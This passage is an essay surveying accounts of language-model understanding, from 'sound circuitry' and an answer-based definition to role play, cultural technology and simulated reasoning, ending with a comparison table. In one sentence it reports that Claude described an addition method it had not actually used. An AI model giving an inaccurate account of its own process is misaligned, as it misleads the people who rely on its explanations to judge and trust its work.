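Queloz and Beckmann call a language model polyphonic, meaning that it has many voices. They compare it to a jury whose members are replaced every morning, with each day's jurors corresponding to one layer of the network. The jurors know only what earlier ones have written in their notes. Some have relevant expertise, while others just count how often a name comes up. Nobody grasps the whole case, but the notes improve, and on the last day the jury has to give a single verdict.

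On their definition, a model understands what it is doing in a particular case if the case correctly activates "sound circuitry" that controls the output. Circuitry is sound to the extent that its internal states correspond to the parts of the subject that matter for the task, and it uses this correspondence to get reliable results. It can consist of several mechanisms that are each inadequate alone, and the combination may differ from case to case.

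This definition separates the depth of a model's understanding (how accurate and general its circuitry is) from its hold (how reliably that circuitry determines the answer). A model that always follows a crude rule could get the same test score as one with an excellent procedure that other circuitry often overrides.

A wrong answer can therefore have several causes. The model may lack sound circuitry, or the circuitry may stay inactive. The circuitry may also be active but work from a wrong representation of the case, or cruder mechanisms may outweigh it. Finally, the model may have had too little computation available before answering. Each cause suggests a different remedy. For example, a model that lacks the right circuitry needs more basic training, whereas one that had too little computation may only need to write out its steps.

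Researchers disagreed about why one network made mistakes. Keyon Vafa and colleagues trained it on the turns of taxi journeys in Manhattan. Nearly all the turns it predicted were legal, but a few implied streets that can't exist, and it did much worse when the researchers forced the taxi to make detours. They concluded that the network had not come close to recovering the real street map. Queloz and Beckmann report that they and a colleague later found an accurate map in the network's internal activity. They traced the mistakes to the signal that tracks the taxi's location. It was too weak on detours and unusually long journeys, so the network sometimes confused one intersection with another, as a driver with a perfect map might if she lost her place on it.

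In logic puzzles, a language model's cruder mechanisms can outweigh a sound one. If all apples are vegetations and all vegetations are institutions, then some apples are institutions. This argument is valid if any apples exist, but models are less likely to accept it than a valid argument about apples and fruit. Researchers have found a circuit that correctly evaluates the form of such arguments, and other mechanisms that respond to how plausible the content is and can override the circuit.

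Mancoridis and colleagues would probably be the harshest critics of Queloz and Beckmann's view that a model has many voices, because they called GPT-4o's understanding an illusion after the model explained a rhyme scheme correctly and then broke it. Queloz and Beckmann reply that something must lie behind the apparent understanding, because the model could state the rule and notice that the lines didn't rhyme. They also admit that nobody can tell from the model's answers whether a suitable circuit was missing, inactive or overruled.

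This reply could make the account impossible to refute, because no failure counts against understanding if other mechanisms might always have overridden a sound circuit. Researchers can test the account by looking for the circuit and strengthening it. This worked for the models that failed to balance brackets, so they did have a hidden ability. Nobody seems to have done the same for GPT-4o's rhymes, so the evidence doesn't yet support either "illusion" or "polyphonic understanding" in that case.

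### Good answers and no ridiculous ones

*Understanding Understanding* avoids questions about internal mechanisms by defining understanding entirely in terms of answers. Its definition starts with a domain, which has four parts:

- Q is a set of questions, and Δ gives the probability that each one comes up.
- A is a set of possible answers, including "I don't know".
- S(q, a) is the score, from 0 to 1, for giving answer a to question q. An answer that scores 0 is ridiculous.

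We then choose a passing grade, PG, such as 0.7, and a maximum rate of ridiculous answers, RID, such as 0.001. If ans(q) is the system's answer to a question that we draw at random according to Δ, the system understands the domain if and only if

average of S(q, ans(q)) ≥ PG

and

probability that S(q, ans(q)) = 0 ≤ RID

Suppose the questions are all sums of two eight-digit numbers, and an answer scores 1 if right and 0 if wrong. A working calculator averages 1 and gives no ridiculous answers, so it understands these sums.

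Now suppose that one question in ten asks for a reason, such as why we carry at ten. Any number the calculator displays in reply scores 0. Its average is 0.9, still well above the passing grade, but it fails because a tenth of its answers are ridiculous, a hundred times the permitted rate. It would fail even if only one question in 500 asked for a reason.

The result changes if an engineer makes the calculator display "I don't know" whenever the question isn't a sum, and the examiner scores this answer 0.2. None of its answers is now ridiculous, and its average is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.92, so it passes again. It would fail only if questions about reasons made up more than 37.5% of the exam. The paper leaves the score for "I don't know" to the examiner, who could reasonably give it 0 for such a basic question. So whether a calculator understands arithmetic depends on who sets the exam. This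 objection isn't fatal, because two people who disagree about the calculator can at least see which questions or scores they disagree about.

The definition treats a lookup table and a calculator alike if they give the same answers. The paper accepts this and holds that looking inside a system adds nothing to what its answers show. Christopher Potts and colleagues, whom it cites as opponents, object that tests are fallible and that developers can tailor systems to them. The Manhattan taxi network's wrong turns suggest another reason to look inside, since they didn't show whether the network lacked a map or had lost track of its position.

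Testing is also difficult in practice. To be 95% confident that a system gives ridiculous answers no more than once in a thousand questions, we would have to ask it about 3,000 random questions and get no ridiculous answers. The paper suggests reducing this number by asking for explanations, because an explanation effectively answers many similar questions. This makes sense for a pupil but is much less safe for GPT-4o, which explained the rhyme scheme and then didn't follow it, or for Claude, which described a method of adding that it hadn't used.

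In 2024, the paper concluded that language models understood only very limited subjects, such as the capitals of countries, and gave too many ridiculous answers on larger ones. Developers have since replaced those models, but anyone can still apply the paper's definition to new ones.

### Accounts that change the subject

Other proposals describe language models without placing them between parroting and understanding. Murray Shanahan, Kyle McDonell and Laria Reynolds suggested in a 2023 article in *Nature* that we think of a chatbot as playing a role. In the game of twenty questions, for example, a person thinks of an object and then answers questions about it. A chatbot may answer in the same way without having chosen anything. We can test this by asking it to produce its final answer several times. It may name a different object each time, all of them consistent with its earlier replies.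 A person would keep to the object they chose, and a model that notes its choice in hidden working before the game begins should do the same.

The idea of role play helps explain why a chatbot's apparent opinions can change from one conversation to the next, but it is less useful for judging whether the chatbot understands anything. An actor can play a doctor from a script without knowing any medicine, though she would need to know a great deal to improvise good advice for a real patient. So even if a chatbot is playing a doctor, we can still ask whether it understands the disease.

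In a 2025 article in *Science*, Henry Farrell, Alison Gopnik, Cosma Shalizi and James Evans compare large models with writing, print, markets and bureaucracies. They describe all of these as cultural and social technologies, which let people use what others have found out. Mitchell and Krakauer had already reported a similar view, that language models are more like libraries or encyclopedias than intelligent agents. On this view, the choice between parroting and understanding doesn't arise, just as people don't ask whether a library understands its books.

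The comparison with a library suggests that a model should do badly where nobody has written down an answer. GPT-6 Astra's proofs of open conjectures count against that. A market is a better comparison, because a price can reflect information that no single trader has. But if a cultural technology can also discover things that nobody knew, it is hard to say what a model would have to do to show that it isn't one.

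Lakel (2025), in *From LLM to LDM*, proposes the name "large discourse model". He argues that the training text carries meaning because it records how people argue, what they take for granted and who may say what in which setting, and that a model that predicts this text learns those patterns too. He complains that the parrot view offers nothing between "mere mimicry" and "genuine comprehension". He would evaluate a system by how well it handles different kinds of discourse, whether its reasoning is coherent, whether it follows accepted norms and whether we can trace its history. His main question is whose positions a model reproduces and whose it suppresses. One could investigate this by checking, for instance, whether a model's advice on a rent dispute follows guides for landlords more closely than guides for tenants.

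This question is worthwhile, but Lakel dismisses the older one too quickly. He calls the parrot view a tautology because, he says, it shows only that an artificial intelligence isn't a human one. But Bender and Koller also predicted that a pure language model would fail at simple sums and at giving advice about bears. Those predictions turned out to be wrong, which couldn't have happened if their view were a tautology.

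Kempt and Lavie keep closer to the original dispute by proposing a category of reasoning without understanding. They call what reasoning models do "simulated reasoning" and count it as a part of what people do when they reason. These models first learn from worked solutions. Further training then rewards them for solutions that people prefer or that a program can verify. The trained models imitate thinking aloud, but Kempt and Lavie deny that they understand the concepts involved.

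Searle pointed out that a simulated storm doesn't make anyone wet. But simulated addition gives real sums, and reasoning seems more like addition, at least when all we want from it is a correct conclusion. Teppo Felin and Matthias Holweg, whom Kempt and Lavie discuss, disagree. They argue that people reason from theories about causes, which rule some things out as impossible, whereas a language model has only statistics about text. Iris van Rooij and colleagues argue that building human-like cognition by computation would require impossible resources. Their argument is about human thought as a whole, so it doesn't show that a model can't reason through a particular problem.

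Queloz and Beckmann describe an experiment in which researchers found that a reasoning model's written steps consist of a small number of moves, such as planning, checking and going back. Signs of these moves were already present in the base model, before it was trained to reason. When a simple program chose the next move and nudged the base model towards it, the base model closed most of the performance gap with the reasoning model. This suggests that training had mainly taught the model when to use abilities it already had. The result fits the idea that the reasoning is real in some sense, but it doesn't show that the model grasps causes in the way that Felin and Holweg require.

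### Nine proposals and four systems

The table applies each proposal to a lookup table of sums up to 99 + 99, a pocket calculator, the chess engine AlphaZero and a current language model. Several entries are judgements that the people who made the proposals might dispute.

| Proposal | Lookup table | Calculator | AlphaZero | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competence without comprehension | Yes | Yes | Yes | "Sorta" comprehends, depending on the task |
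| Three tiers | None | Principles only, for sums | Probably concepts | All three, depending on the task |
| Sound circuitry in control | No | Yes, for sums | Probably, for chess | Varies from case to case |
| Fractured understanding | No understanding | Understands sums, without fractures | Some understanding, probably fractured | Probably fractured |
| Good answers, none ridiculous | Passes for its own sums | Passes for sums, fails on reasons | May pass for moves, fails on reasons | Depends on the questions |
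| Role play | No | No | No | Yes |
| Cultural technology | Yes | Yes | Doubtful, as it learned without human games | Yes |
| Discourse model | No | No | No | Yes |
| Simulated reasoning | No | No | No, as it doesn't reason in words | Yes, if trained to reason |

"Competence without comprehension" hardly separates the first three systems. Role play and discourse models distinguish language models from all the other systems, but they apply equally to good and bad answers, so they don't help anyone decide which to trust. Only the three tiers, sound circuitry, and Freeborn's account clearly distinguish the calculator from the lookup table when both give the same sums. The definition based on answers can't, although it best distinguishes a system that can only add from one that can also explain.

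### When a new name adds nothing

One could object that all these proposals only relabel the dispute. People who argued about whether a model understands can now argue about whether its understanding is "polyphonic" or "fractured" without having learned anything new about the model. One way to check a proposal is to replace its new term with a meaningless one and see whether any predictions still follow from it.

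Sound circuitry passes this check. Strengthening the taxi network's signal for its position should prevent many of the illegal turns if the network has a good map but loses track of where it is, and shouldn't help much if it has no map. Freeborn's hypothesis also passes, because it predicts that networks will fail after certain small changes and that pressure towards simpler solutions will reduce such failures. So does the definition based on answers, which gives a definite result for any system once the examiner has fixed the questions and scores. The three tiers pass more narrowly, because their predictions about new cases come from the features and circuits that researchers have found, and somebody who refuses to call any of these "understanding" would make the same predictions.

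The idea of simulated reasoning leads to some testable predictions. If the written steps help produce the answer, a model should do worse when it can't write them, as Qwen did with the invented languages, and changing a step should often change the answer. Calling the process "reasoning" doesn't seem to predict anything more. The idea of role play leads to a definite prediction about how a model plays twenty questions, but not about whether it understands medicine.

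"Competence without comprehension" fails the check if people use it only as a verdict on a system they have already examined. It is useful when they specify what is missing, as Skemp did for pupils who know a rule but not the reason for it. The objection doesn't apply in quite the same way to "cultural technology" and "discourse models", because these categories weren't meant to settle whether a model understands. They raise the questions of who wrote the training text and who benefits from the model, which matter whether or not the model understands anything.

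A sceptic can accept every successful prediction and still deny that a model understands. She can point out that sound circuitry, Freeborn's conditions and the definition based on answers all imply that a calculator understands sums. If she finds that absurd, she has to say what else understanding requires. She might require an ability to explain carrying, or to carry at sixty when adding minutes, and we can test a language model for both. If she requires conscious experience, none of these proposals provides a test for it.
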